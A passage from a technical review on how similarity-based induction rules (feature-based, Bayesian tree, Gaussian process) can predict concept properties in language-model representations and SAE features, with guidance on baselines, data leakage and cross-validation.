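If the attributes are has wings, lays eggs, flies and sings, robin is (1, 1, 1, 1) and penguin is (1, 1, 0, 0). If robins have the new property, the weights become (1, 1, 1, 1), and the prediction for penguin is 2/2 = 1, because robins have every attribute that penguins have. If penguins have the new property instead, the weights become (1, 1, 0, 0), and the prediction for robin is 2/4 = 0.5, because penguins have only half of the robin's attributes.

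The model therefore predicts stronger inferences toward concepts with shorter lists. Sloman and Wisniewski explain the case of tigers and buffaloes this way. In people's attribute ratings, the vector for buffaloes is shorter than the vector for tigers.

Learning that a concept has the property changes the prediction only if the network doesn't already fully predict it. If we already know that penguins have the property, a(P) is 1, and learning it again changes nothing. If we instead learn that bats, whose list is (1, 0, 1, 0), have the property, the network's output for bat is 0.5 before the change. The weight for flying then rises from 0 to 0.5, and the prediction for robin rises from 0.5 to 0.63. This explains why diverse known concepts help more than similar ones. It also explains why a very different concept adds little if it shares few attributes with the target.

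With attributes coded as 0 or 1, the weights can never fall, so the model cannot explain why adding a fact about aardvarks weakens the inference from flies to bees. Sloman and Wisniewski suggest letting every weight decay a little at each update. Adding the fact about aardvarks would then lower the weights on the attributes of flies, because aardvarks have few of those attributes.

The model has one adjustable cutoff, below which it ignores attribute ratings. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at between 0.59 and 0.97 in five sets of human judgments. But Sanjana and Tenenbaum report that it fits the two sets from Osherson and colleagues significantly worse than the similarity-coverage model does. A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that one rule is better than another.

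Sloman and Wisniewski also tested whether similarity matters for familiar properties. They asked 48 students to rate, for example, how likely it is that Siamese cats hate salted peanuts, and then how likely it is if collies hate them. They then removed the part of the animals' similarity that correlated with the first rating. The remaining part had a correlation with the second rating of 0.43 for properties that students could rarely explain and 0.40 for properties that students could usually explain. Similarity therefore mattered in both cases, but it accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the second rating.

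Removing the first rating matters for neural networks too. A model may give a high probability to "canaries can queem" only because it gives a high probability to most sentences about canaries. The comparison therefore has to include the probability the model gave before it was given the new fact.

Sloman's rule needs a list of attributes for each concept. In a language model, the SAE feature strengths for a concept's activation could serve as that list because they are non-negative and mostly zero. However, a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features for every token, so its lists vary less in length, and differences in length produce the asymmetry.

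### Bayesian inference over a tree

The Bayesian approach asks which sets of concepts the property might belong to. Each possible set is a hypothesis h. The probability that the target has the property, given the known examples X, is the total probability of the hypotheses that include it:

P(t has the property | X) = Σ P(h | X), summed over every h that contains t.

Bayes' rule gives P(h | X) in proportion to the prior probability P(h) times the likelihood P(X | h). Sanjana and Tenenbaum assume that the examples are a random sample from the set of things with the property. If h contains |h| kinds of animal, n examples have the likelihood

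P(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

if they all belong to h, and zero otherwise. This is the size principle. Small sets that contain all the examples become more probable as the number of examples grows, because a random sample from a large set would probably have been more varied.

Similarity determines which hypotheses are considered. Clustering the four animals in the table by similarity joins robin with sparrow, then adds penguin, then whale. If robins have the property, the hypotheses are that it belongs to robins alone, robins and sparrows, the three birds, or all four animals. With equal priors, their likelihoods of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 give them probabilities of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. The last three hypotheses include sparrows, so the probability that sparrows have the property is their sum, 0.52. The probabilities for penguins and whales are 0.28 and 0.12.

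If three different robins turn out to have the property, the likelihoods become 1, 1/8, 1/27 and 1/64. The prediction for sparrow falls to 0.15, because it is now more likely that only robins have the property.

Sanjana and Tenenbaum told 24 participants that they were training as veterinarians and asked how likely horses were to catch a disease that had appeared in certain animals. Participants generalized less from three examples of the same species than from one. The difference was small but statistically significant, and in the same direction for all five species tested. The similarity-coverage model predicts no difference, since repeating a species changes neither similarity nor coverage.

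However, single clusters are too rigid a set of hypotheses. The clusters that contain both cows and squirrels are the same as those that contain both chimps and squirrels, so the model makes the same prediction about horses whichever pair has a disease, even though horses are much more similar to cows than to chimps. Sanjana and Tenenbaum therefore add unions of two or three clusters, with a lower prior for each additional cluster. This allows a property to appear in separate branches of the tree, as when two groups of animals evolve the same trait independently.

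The union hypotheses change the predictions in the four-animal example. Suppose each additional cluster makes a hypothesis ten times less probable. If robins and whales both have the property, the rule gives a probability of 0.64 that penguins have it too. Most of the remaining probability goes to sets that contain whales and robins, with or without sparrows, but not penguins. If robins and sparrows have the property, the probability for penguins is only 0.40. The more varied pair supports a broader conclusion, as it also seems to in people's judgments.

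The Bayesian model predicted people's judgments somewhat better than the similarity-coverage model did in all three data sets that Sanjana and Tenenbaum examined. The advantage remained when they fitted each model's single parameter on 80% of the data and tested the models on the rest.

The source of the tree mattered more. The tree that predicted well came from people's own similarity ratings. Predictions were much worse with the true evolutionary tree of the ten mammals, or with trees built from how words occur together in text. This suggests that a tree for predicting a language model should come from that model's own representations, even where it differs from the evolutionary tree.

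### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process also starts from prior probabilities, but it assigns them to numbers instead of sets. Before any measurement, the values of the property for all concepts have a joint normal distribution, and the covariance between two concepts' values is their similarity. Similar concepts are therefore likely to have similar values. After the measurements, the best prediction for the target is

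ŷₜ = μ + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ).

Here k is the list of the target's similarities to the known concepts, K is the table of similarities among the known concepts, and y is the list of the known concepts' measured values. The constant μ is the expected value for a concept we know nothing about, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

Take robin as +1 and whale as −1 again, with μ and σ² both zero. The similarity between robin and whale is 0.1, and multiplying the inverse of K by y gives weights of 1.11 for robin and −1.11 for whale. The predictions are

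sparrow: 1.11 × 0.9 − 1.11 × 0.1 = 0.89,

penguin: 1.11 × 0.5 − 1.11 × 0.4 = 0.11.

Nearest neighbor gave the same answer for both birds. The Gaussian process gives a clear yes for sparrow and almost no preference for penguin. It also gives the variance of each prediction,

vₜ = sₜₜ − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k,

which is 0.19 for sparrow and 0.63 for penguin. If a concept has the property whenever its value is above zero, the probabilities are 98% for sparrow and 56% for penguin.

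Inverting K corrects for overlap among the known concepts. If we know only that robins have a property, the prediction for penguins is 0.5. Learning that sparrows also have it raises the prediction only to 0.53, because sparrows are so similar to robins. Learning instead that whales have it raises the prediction to 0.82. Adding up the similarities to penguins would give 1.0 for robins and sparrows and 0.9 for robins and whales, wrongly ranking the less diverse pair higher.

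The same correction can produce exceptions to monotonicity. If penguins have the property, the prediction for robin is 0.5. If whales also have it, the prediction falls to 0.43, even though the similarity between robin and whale is positive. Penguins and whales share something that robins lack, and learning that whales have the property makes it more likely that the property depends on what they share. The similarity-coverage model's prediction rises instead, from 0.58 to 0.63.

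A Gaussian process does not reproduce Sloman's asymmetry. If each concept's similarity to itself is 1, the prediction from robin to penguin is the same as from penguin to robin. Using raw dot products of the attribute lists as similarities produces an asymmetry in the opposite direction, because the rule then divides by the squared length of the known concept's vector instead of the target's. It gives 0.5 from robin to penguin and 1 from penguin to robin. A researcher who expects asymmetries like those in people should therefore check their direction before using vectors of different lengths.

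The noise term σ² controls how far a single measurement can move the prediction. With σ² = 0.5, the predictions for sparrow and penguin shrink to 0.57 and 0.07. People seem to make a similar adjustment depending on the kind of property. Heit describes an experiment in which participants learned that one sample of an invented substance, floridium, conducted electricity, and that one member of an invented tribe, the Barratos, was obese. They were willing to generalize conductivity to most or all floridium but were reluctant to generalize obesity to other Barratos.

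The formula requires the similarity table to be a possible covariance table, which means that no weighted combination of the values may have a negative variance. Tables of cosines always meet this condition, but ratings that people give pair by pair may not. If there are more known concepts than dimensions in the vectors, K has no inverse, so the formula also needs a small positive σ².

The covariances can also come from a graph. Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning* (2009), connect concepts in a tree or another graph and assume that the property usually changes little along each connection. In one common form, the probability of a set of values f is proportional to

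exp(−½ Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)² − |f|²/2σ₀²),

where the sum runs over the connections, wᵢⱼ is the strength of each, and σ₀² limits how large the values can become. This is a Gaussian process with K = (L + I/σ₀²)⁻¹, where L, the graph Laplacian, is a matrix that records the connections. Two concepts are then similar if strong connections link them, directly or through other nodes.

Replacing a similarity table with a tree discards some information. In a tree, penguin, robin and sparrow must all be equally similar to whale, because their branches join each other before joining whale's. Averaging their three similarities to whale gives 0.2 for each. With robin at +1 and whale at −1, this tree gives 0.88 for sparrow, almost the same as before, but 0.38 for penguin instead of 0.11. The tree omits the fact that penguins, unlike other birds, live much as whales do. This omission probably improves the prediction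 for a property of the skeleton, but worsens it for a property that depends on living in the sea.

### The right similarity depends on the property

All of these rules use one similarity table for every property, which is a problem in cases like Misra's hawks and tigers. Heit and Rubinstein (1994) found the same split between anatomy and behavior in people's judgments, and Heit's review lists the finding that similarity depends on the property among the field's main results.

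The difference is especially clear among people who know a subject well. In *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, Coley, Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment with commercial fishermen and undergraduates. Both groups saw pairs of sea creatures that shared either "a property called theta" or "a disease called theta", and chose which other creatures would share it. The undergraduates used taxonomic similarity in both cases. The fishermen used it only for the property, and expected the disease to spread through the food chain to animals that eat the infected ones.

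They did not make the reverse inference, that the animals an infected animal eats also have the disease. This is a problem for any rule that uses a symmetric similarity table, in which a predator is as similar to its prey as the prey is to the predator.

Knowledge of a subject can also override the preference for varied evidence. Coley and colleagues report that undergraduates in Michigan chose the more varied pair of mammals as better evidence about all mammals 96% of the time. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who depend on local plants and animals, did so 38% of the time. They often reasoned about habitat or feeding, for example that very different animals were unlikely to catch the same disease. American tree experts did not favor the more varied pairs of trees either, which suggests that the difference comes more from knowledge than from culture.

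People still seem to use similarity when they have no time to think. In an experiment on inferences about composers, people with little musical training gave 4.45 out of 7 to inferences that should be strong based on similarity or diversity, and 2.80 to those that should be weak. Musicians gave 4.18 and 3.53, a difference that was not reliable, but when they had to answer quickly, they gave 4.24 and 3.02.

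A single similarity table may therefore predict a model's answers better for unfamiliar properties than for those where the model has learned specific relations. A language model trained on text about food chains could answer more like the fishermen than the undergraduates.

One reply to this objection is to use a different structure for each kind of property. Kemp and Tenenbaum use a tree for anatomical properties and a food web for diseases. The food web has a direction, so a disease can pass more easily from prey to predator than back. For properties that require a minimum amount of some quantity, such as strength, they use a line that orders animals by that quantity. Using several structures explains more of what people do, but someone has to choose the structure for each property. Researchers should choose using only the known concepts, because if they choose after seeing the answers,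 they can explain almost any result.

The other reply keeps a single set of attributes and changes their weights to suit the context. Heit, in *Features of Similarity and Category-Based Induction*, applies an older model of this kind to induction, the contrast model of the psychologist Amos Tversky. In that model, the similarity of concepts A and B is

s(A, B) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A),

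where f measures the combined importance of the attributes that both have, that only A has, and that only B has. The importance of an attribute can change with the context. Similarity can also be asymmetric, if α and β differ.

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that the similarities of penguin in the table are averages of two more specific ones. For anatomy, penguin has a similarity of 0.8 to robin and 0.1 to whale. For habits, these are 0.2 and 0.7. Robin and whale have a similarity of 0.1 in both respects. With robin at +1 and whale at −1, the Gaussian process gives penguin 0.78 using anatomy alone and −0.56 using habits alone. If w is the weight on anatomy and 1 − w the weight on habits, the prediction is

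ŷ = (1.2w − 0.5)/0.9,

which is positive only if anatomy receives more than about 42% of the weight. The earlier result of 0.11 came from giving both equal weight, which was an arbitrary choice.

In *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control, Part 2*, Giallanza, Rogers and Cohen propose a way to infer the weights from the examples themselves. Their neural network averages the representations of several objects that belong together and infers from this average the context they share. It then judges whether other objects fit that context. For instance, a raven and a robin suggest that the kind of animal matters, while a raven and a skunk suggest that color does.

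In simulations by Giallanza and colleagues, this was the only model they tried that performed comparably to people on all of the earlier tasks. In one of those tasks, adults who see one green pepper called a "fep" extend the word to other peppers, while adults who see three green ones extend it only to green peppers. The Bayesian model explains the same change by the size principle, so the result alone does not show that people change their weights. Giallanza and colleagues acknowledge that the idea that similarity changes with context is old, and present inferring the context as the new part.

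Reweighting requires more than one known concept, because a researcher who knows only about robins can't tell whether anatomy or habits matter. With enough known concepts, the researcher can try several sets of weights, predict each known concept's properties from the others, and keep the weights that predict best. With a language model, the researcher could also use context to change the weights, by placing "penguin" after a sentence about skeletons or one about diet and computing a separate similarity table for each.

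### Choosing a rule

One known concept is too little data to estimate weights or noise, but similarity to it is usually enough to rank the targets. The coverage term doesn't affect the ranking within a category. In the example, sparrow and penguin both received 0.40 for coverage, and only whale received less. Coverage is more useful earlier, for deciding which concept to measure. Robin covers the birds better than penguin does, so measuring robin first gives more information about the rest. If attribute lists are available and differ greatly in length, Sloman's rule is worth trying, because it is the only one of these rules in which the target's attributes determine the direction of the asymmetry.

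A Gaussian process is the best choice when many concepts are known. It accepts positive and negative cases and measured quantities, and it does not count near duplicates twice. Its variance shows which targets are far from everything measured, and these are good candidates for the next measurement. The matrix inversion becomes slow with tens of thousands of known concepts, but it takes a fraction of a second for the few hundred SAE features that researchers have typically been able to steer. For yes-or-no properties that probably follow a taxonomy, Bayesian inference over a tree is a reasonable alternative, and its hypotheses are easier to read. It should include the size principle only if the known cases are a random sample of things with the property. Researchers usually choose which concepts to measure, and in that case three positive results for similar concepts are no evidence that the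 property is narrow.

Properties with exceptions need more care. Because most birds fly, any rule based on overall similarity is likely to predict that penguins fly too. *Category vs. Object Knowledge in Category-based Induction* (Murphy and Ross, 2010) describes the conflict between the evidence that birds fly and the evidence that animals above a certain size tend not to. Similarity to other birds mostly reflects the first. To use the second, the rule needs body size as a separate attribute with its own weight. *An integrated account of generalization across objects and features* (Kemp, Shafto and Tenenbaum) combines inference from other objects with the same property and inference from other properties of the same object.

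Measuring an exception also helps. Suppose robins are known to fly (+1) and ostriches are known not to (−1), and ostriches have a similarity of 0.5 to robins and 0.7 to penguins. The Gaussian process then predicts −0.4 for penguins, which has the correct sign, whereas it predicted 0.5 from robins alone. Allowing for noise without measuring any exceptions would only have moved the prediction closer to zero. The Bayesian tree can handle exceptions through unions of clusters, such as all songbirds together with all hawks, but it too needs at least one negative case to favor such a union over all birds.

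No rule can find an exception that looks ordinary in the similarity table. If penguins were as similar to robins as sparrows are, and no measured bird were flightless, each rule would predict flight for penguins as confidently as for sparrows. A researcher who suspects exceptions should therefore measure some unusual members of a category, even though typical members give better coverage.

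## How to check that similarity adds anything

A rule can predict the properties of held-out concepts well even if similarity contributes nothing. If only one animal in ten has some property, a rule that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time. The test is whether a rule that uses the similarity table predicts better than simpler rules that ignore it.

The researcher tests the similarity rule and each baseline, or simpler rule, on the same held-out concepts, which they did not use to choose the layer, the similarity measure or the rule. If the similarity rule predicts better than the baselines, the researcher repeats the test on categories not included in the first comparison, and then on another model.

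With a few dozen concepts, a researcher can hold out one at a time and predict it from all the others, which is called leave-one-out. With hundreds, the researcher need only split them into five groups and predict each group from the other four, as Duan did.

Cases are easy to overcount. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 cases if the claim is about new people. Similarly, activations from 20 sentences about each of 48 animals give only 48 cases if the claim is about new animals, and all 20 sentences about an animal must be on the same side of the split.

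### Baselines

The simplest baseline predicts the property's most common value for every concept. A baseline that uses categories is usually harder to beat. It needs only a category label for the target, such as "bird", and predicts the value that most known members of that category have. If predictions from similarity are no more accurate than this baseline, similarity adds nothing beyond the categories.

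Frequency is another predictor that is easy to measure. A model may assign more attributes to dogs than to okapis because dogs appear more often in its training data. For an SAE feature, the equivalent is how often it is active.

Activation size, meaning how strongly a feature activates when it is active, matters most for predicting the effects of interventions. In Duan's tests on GPT-2, predictors that left out activation size raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.39 over frequency alone, but by only 0.25 over activation size alone. Reporting only the frequency baseline would have made the gain look more than 50% larger. Researchers can also equalize the size of the interventions, although Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, found that the choice of method can change the comparison.

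The target's other properties can also serve as a baseline. Ecologists often estimate a species' missing traits from those of its relatives. *A real data-driven simulation strategy to select an imputation method* reviews cases where information about descent improved estimates of several mammal traits but reduced errors by less than 1% for a set of bird traits that follow descent only moderately. Other traits of the same bird were often enough to estimate the missing ones.

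Some rules don't use the known concept. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) examined systems that predict whether one word implies another, as "robin" implies "animal". These systems seemed to learn less about how the two words relate than about one of them, for instance that "animal" is often the name of a category. A researcher can check for this by replacing the known concept with an unrelated one and seeing whether the prediction changes.

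The researcher can shuffle the similarity table by keeping all its numbers but assigning the concepts to its rows and columns at random. The researcher repeats the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times and counts how often a shuffled table predicts as well as the real one. A stricter version shuffles concepts only within categories, so robin can swap places with penguin but not with whale.

Shuffling cannot show whether the useful similarities come from what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, recommends repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. In its demonstration, a small classifier had some success at predicting the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences from the activations of an untrained language model. Animal names could have similar vectors before any training because of their spelling. For example, "blackbird" and "bluebird"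 may share the token "bird". The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, but that would be useless here because a rotation leaves every cosine unchanged.

SAEs need a similar check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some of their weights at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. An SAE's good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that the cosines between its decoder directions are informative. Stronger evidence would be that these cosines predict concepts' properties better than cosines from a partly random SAE do.

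Researchers should decide what result would count as success before they run the comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares SAE features with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity. Under a rule set in advance, the paper's main claim would stand only if the SAE did significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The baselines also have to be strong. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a case in which a stronger baseline, built directly from the model's activations, reduced the apparent advantage of classifiers that used SAE features.

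### Which animals fly

A hypothetical example has nine animals: four flying birds (robin, sparrow, finch and hawk), a penguin, three flightless mammals (mouse, rat and squirrel) and a bat. Each animal's nearest neighbor is in its own class, and neither the penguin nor the bat is any other animal's nearest neighbor.

With leave-one-out, nearest neighbor gets the four flying birds right, because each has another flying bird as its neighbor. It also gets the three flightless mammals right, but it predicts that the penguin flies and that the bat does not, so it scores 7 of 9. Category majority makes the same two mistakes, because most of the other birds fly and most of the other mammals do not, whichever animal is held out. The two methods therefore have the same score, and similarity adds nothing here.

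Nearest neighbor's 7 of 9 looks like a success when compared with the wrong baseline. Always answering "flies" scores 5. A fully shuffled table scores 4 on average, and a table shuffled within classes scores 5. The second shuffle keeps each neighbor in the right class, but it sometimes makes the penguin a robin's neighbor, which causes an error that a majority vote among birds avoids. Nearest neighbor can therefore beat both shuffled tables and still predict no better than a method that only uses which animals are birds.

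The most-common-value baseline can also mislead if the researcher recalculates it after each removal. Holding out an animal that flies leaves a tie of four to four, and holding out a flightless one leaves five to three in favor of flying. The baseline then gets every flightless animal wrong and gives no answer for those that fly. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the most common value once, from separate data.

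Similarity helps when exceptions resemble one another. If we add an ostrich to the set, and it and the penguin are each other's nearest neighbors, the nearest-neighbor method gets both right. It misses only the bat, because the set has no other flying mammal, and scores 9 of 10. Category majority still predicts that both birds fly, and scores 7 of 10.

Two extra correct answers are weak evidence that nearest neighbor is the better rule. The two rules disagree only on the penguin and the ostrich, and if neither rule were better, both disagreements would favor nearest neighbor a quarter of the time. With five disagreements, the chance of all five favoring it would be about 3%. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, but these two aren't, because nearest neighbor predicts each bird from the other.

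Standard error bars can understate this uncertainty. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) tested a common way of calculating 95% confidence intervals from cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Across 2,047 datasets, the intervals contained the right value only 55% of the time.

### Random splits and whole-category splits

Leave-one-out testing shows whether the rule works for another animal from a class that already has known members. The researcher has to hold out a whole class, such as all the birds, to find out whether the rule works for a new one.

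In the ten-animal example, this leaves three flightless mammals and the bat as the known animals. Category majority has no known birds to use, so the baseline becomes the most common value among these four. It predicts that no bird flies, which is right for 2 of the 6. Nearest neighbor scores 6 of 6 if the bat is the closest mammal to each flying bird but not to the penguin or the ostrich, and 2 of 6 if the mouse is the closest mammal to all six. Either result is compatible with the earlier 9 of 10, because the first test never used the similarities between birds and mammals.

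Ecologists have studied this problem for longer because related species, like neighboring places, tend to be alike. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (2017), Roberts, Bahn and colleagues recommend holding out whole blocks of related data. In their simulations and case studies, random splits made prediction errors look too small. In *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025), random splits overstated AUC by up to 0.16 for models that predict where a plant and a fish live. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

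Whole-category splits can instead overstate the error for cases within the familiar range because, as Roberts and colleagues point out, removing a block may also remove a whole range of conditions from the known data. A researcher who has measured a random sample of 300 features and wants to predict the rest of the dictionary needs a random split. One who has studied only features for animals and wants to predict features for legal terms should hold out whole categories.

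*Exploring the functional composition of the human microbiome* uses whole-category splits, leaving out one biological class at a time, when predicting whether a species of microbe lives in one area of the body or several. For each tree held out, *Global relationships in tree functional traits* also removes only its close relatives from the known data, usually those in the same genus, and keeps more distant ones. For a language model, this would mean predicting the properties of "sparrow" from "hawk" and "penguin" but not "finch". Gradually removing more relatives would show how close the known concepts have to be for the predictions to work.

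### Errors that inflate the score

Some concepts are nearly the same thing under two names. "Cougar" and "puma" are the same animal, so if one is known and the other is held out, nearest neighbor works just by copying the known concept's properties. Near-duplicates can be common. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-center hardware, a random split would have left 75% of the test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. Grouping near-duplicates before splitting reduced this to zero.

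The researcher can check for near-duplicates across the split by plotting each held-out concept's similarity to its nearest known concept. *Refnd* (2026) does this for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and finds that a random split leaves many test sequences nearly identical to a training sequence. If the score drops sharply when the researcher removes such pairs, it came mostly from matching near-duplicates. Nearest neighbor is especially prone to this problem. When Roth copied test cases into the training data, it was among the methods whose scores rose most.

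A control task can detect a concept that is on both sides of the split. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in 2019 to test classifiers trained on activations. The researcher repeats the procedure with random labels and subtracts the resulting accuracy from the accuracy with the true labels. If every concept keeps one random label across all its sentences, no rule can predict the label of an unseen concept, so accuracy clearly above chance on the random labels means that some concepts are on both sides. The test would miss the overlap if "cougar" were on one side and "puma" on the other, because these two names for the same animal each get their own random label.

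Prior knowledge causes a different error. A model told that robins have hollow bones may expect the same of sparrows only because it read about sparrows' bones during training. It would then give the same answer if the prompt didn't mention robins. Using an invented word for the property guards against this, because the model won't have read which animals have it.

A third variable can drive both the similarity and the property. Suppose predicted and measured values have a correlation of 0.5, and word frequency has a correlation of 0.7 with each. The partial correlation, which removes the part that frequency explains, is

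r = (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.02.

Almost nothing is left after this correction. Duan made a similar correction for the size of steering effects. If the goal is only prediction, such a variable is not always harmful, because the predictions may hold as long as frequency and the property stay related. But then frequency can be used to predict the property without a similarity table, and the predictions can fail in a new category where that relation is different. The correction can also remove too much. For example, body size affects both how similar animals are and whether they fly, so subtracting its influence would discard some of the information that makes similarity useful.

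Choosing the layer on the test set can make similarity seem to predict a property when it doesn't. Suppose a model has 36 layers, none of which predicts a yes-or-no property better than chance, and the test set has 30 concepts. If the layers' scores were independent, the best layer's accuracy would average about 69%. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation would be smaller, but not zero. Roth found that choosing among model configurations by their test results raised AUC by an average of 0.04 on datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Most of this increase came from exploiting noise, which has a larger effect in smaller datasets, and studies of concepts often have far fewer cases.

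This error shows when the chosen layer does much worse on fresh concepts. Nested cross-validation prevents it. For each group of held-out concepts, the researcher chooses the layer by cross-validation among the remaining concepts, then predicts the held-out group. Different groups may end up with different layers, so the final score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. This protection is limited if researchers keep revising the procedure after seeing the score. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) notes that repeated selection on the same validation data adds a second source of optimistic bias.

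Centering concept vectors on a mean that includes the held-out concepts is probably a minor fault. In Roth's experiments, calculating averages for normalization from all the data, including the test cases, changed AUC by at most 0.005, though Roth studied ordinary data tables and not activations.

A rule can have high precision and still miss most of the features it should find, so precision should be reported with recall. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of true positives that the rule finds. Suppose 30 of 300 features have a harmful side effect. A rule that flags three of those 30 and nothing else has a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%. A rule that flags all 300 has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%. The F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), is about 0.18 for both rules. Accuracy would be misleading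 here, because a rule that flags nothing is right for 90% of the features.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of dogs and cats but not for other animals. As a prediction of when the neuron is active, the label "dog" has perfect precision, although it misses the cats, and "animal" has perfect recall, although it wrongly includes other animals. Neither measure alone identifies the right label, "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly removing correct labels or adding wrong ones. Only five, including F1 and ordinary correlation, reliably gave lower scores in both tests.

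### When to withhold a prediction

Some targets have no close neighbor among the known concepts, and for these it may be better to give no prediction. To find a cutoff, the researcher can group held-out concepts by their cosine to the nearest known concept and score each group separately. Here are invented results for 150 concepts:

| Cosine to nearest known concept | Concepts | Nearest neighbor right | Category majority right |
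|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 40 | 37 | 33 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 49 | 47 |
| below 0.6 | 50 | 33 | 38 |

Overall, the two rules are almost tied, with 119 and 118 correct predictions out of 150. But using nearest neighbor above 0.6 and category majority below it gives 124. If the categories are unknown, the researcher can withhold predictions for the 50 concepts below 0.6 and be right on 86 of the other 100. The researcher should report the share of concepts left without a prediction along with the accuracy, just as recall is reported with precision. The researcher should also test the cutoff on new concepts, because these 150 were used to choose it.

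Rules that give probabilities should be checked for calibration. For example, about 80% of the predictions made with a probability of 80% should come true. With a Gaussian process, the cutoff can be based on the variance instead of the cosine. It is reasonable to withhold a prediction if its variance is almost as large as it was before any measurements.

A small variance is less informative, because it depends on the similarities and the assumed noise, not on the measured values. With robin and whale known and no noise, the variance for sparrow was 0.19, and it would be the same whether the property was flying or having a seven-letter name. We can only tell whether similarity helps predict the property by testing predictions on held-out concepts.

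A similarity cutoff that works for one dictionary may fail for another. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a small artificial model with known concepts and matched each concept to one of an SAE's decoder directions. The cosine similarity between a concept and its matched direction was correlated with the logarithm of how specifically ablating that direction affected the concept. The correlation was 0.86 in a well-trained SAE and 0.47 in a poorly trained one.

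Bal also examined a public SAE for GPT-2 and found that a handful of its decoder directions were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. A researcher can check for this problem by counting how often each known concept is a nearest neighbor. If one concept is the nearest neighbor of birds, tools and legal terms, predictions that rely on it deserve little trust, even when the cosine is above the cutoff.

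## Predicting the properties a model already associates with a concept

Properties are a convenient test for prediction rules because people have already listed them for thousands of words. Psychologists ask participants to write down the properties that come to mind for a word, then count how many people gave each one, producing tables called property norms. *An analysis of property inference methods* (Rosenfeld and Erk, 2022) shows part of the entry for "knife" in the norms that McRae and colleagues published in 2005. Of 30 participants, 19 listed "a utensil", 18 listed "found in kitchens" and 14 listed "is dangerous".

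In property inference, a researcher hides one concept's list of properties and tries to reconstruct it from the concept's vector and the lists of other concepts. The McRae norms cover 541 nouns and 2,526 attributes, but participants listed only 7,259 of the almost 1.4 million possible pairs, or about 13 attributes per noun. The lists include only what people thought to mention, and a model may associate the nouns with many other attributes.

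### Why similar words should share attributes

Erk (2016), in *What do you know about an alligator*, argues that word vectors, although they come from text, should help to predict whether something has a tail if they reflect the words immediately around a noun. Those words are often adjectives that describe the noun or verbs that take it as an object, and both restrict which nouns can appear there. For example, things that people eat are usually edible, and only physical things have a color, apart from figurative uses. Two nouns that go with many of the same adjectives and verbs therefore probably share many attributes.

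Erk imagines someone who doesn't know what an alligator is but knows that crocodiles are dangerous animals and trout are edible animals. If this person notices that "alligator" appears in much the same contexts as "crocodile" and in somewhat similar contexts to "trout", they should think alligators are more likely to be dangerous than edible. They should be most confident that alligators are animals, because crocodiles and trout both are.

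The argument requires narrow contexts, because words that often appear in the same document, such as "alligator" and "swamp", may share few attributes. Erk reviews an experiment by Baroni and Lenci that compared a noun's similarity to members of the same class (alligator and toad) with its similarity to other related words, such as its parts (alligator and jaw). Members of the same class were clearly more similar when the vectors counted only two words on either side of the noun, but the difference was very slight when they counted words across whole documents. Fagarasan and colleagues (2015), whose work Rosenfeld and Erk describe, also got their best predictions of the McRae attributes with a two-word window.

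Language models use much longer contexts, so their vectors may mix the two kinds of similarity. In an example from *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, which uses embeddings based on the language model ALBERT, "vehicle" has a similarity of 0.82 to "headlight" but only 0.70 to "sled". A rule that weights concepts by similarity would therefore rely more on headlights than on sleds to infer the attributes of vehicles.

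Erk limits the argument to nouns with a single sense and to attributes that apply to every member of a category. Similarities can also be misleading because of the text they are computed from. In one set of vectors built from newspapers, the nearest neighbor of "westerner" was "captive", because of stories about kidnappings. Even if two concepts clearly share many attributes, their similarity does not show which ones.

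### Four ways to infer attributes

The simplest method that Rosenfeld and Erk tested comes from Johns and Jones (2012). It adds up the known concepts' values for an attribute, weighting each value by the concept's cosine similarity to the target, raised to a power. A higher power makes distant concepts count less. With a power of 1, a concept with a cosine of 0.9 counts 1.8 times as much as one with a cosine of 0.5. With a power of 10, it counts about 357 times as much, and the method behaves almost like nearest neighbor.

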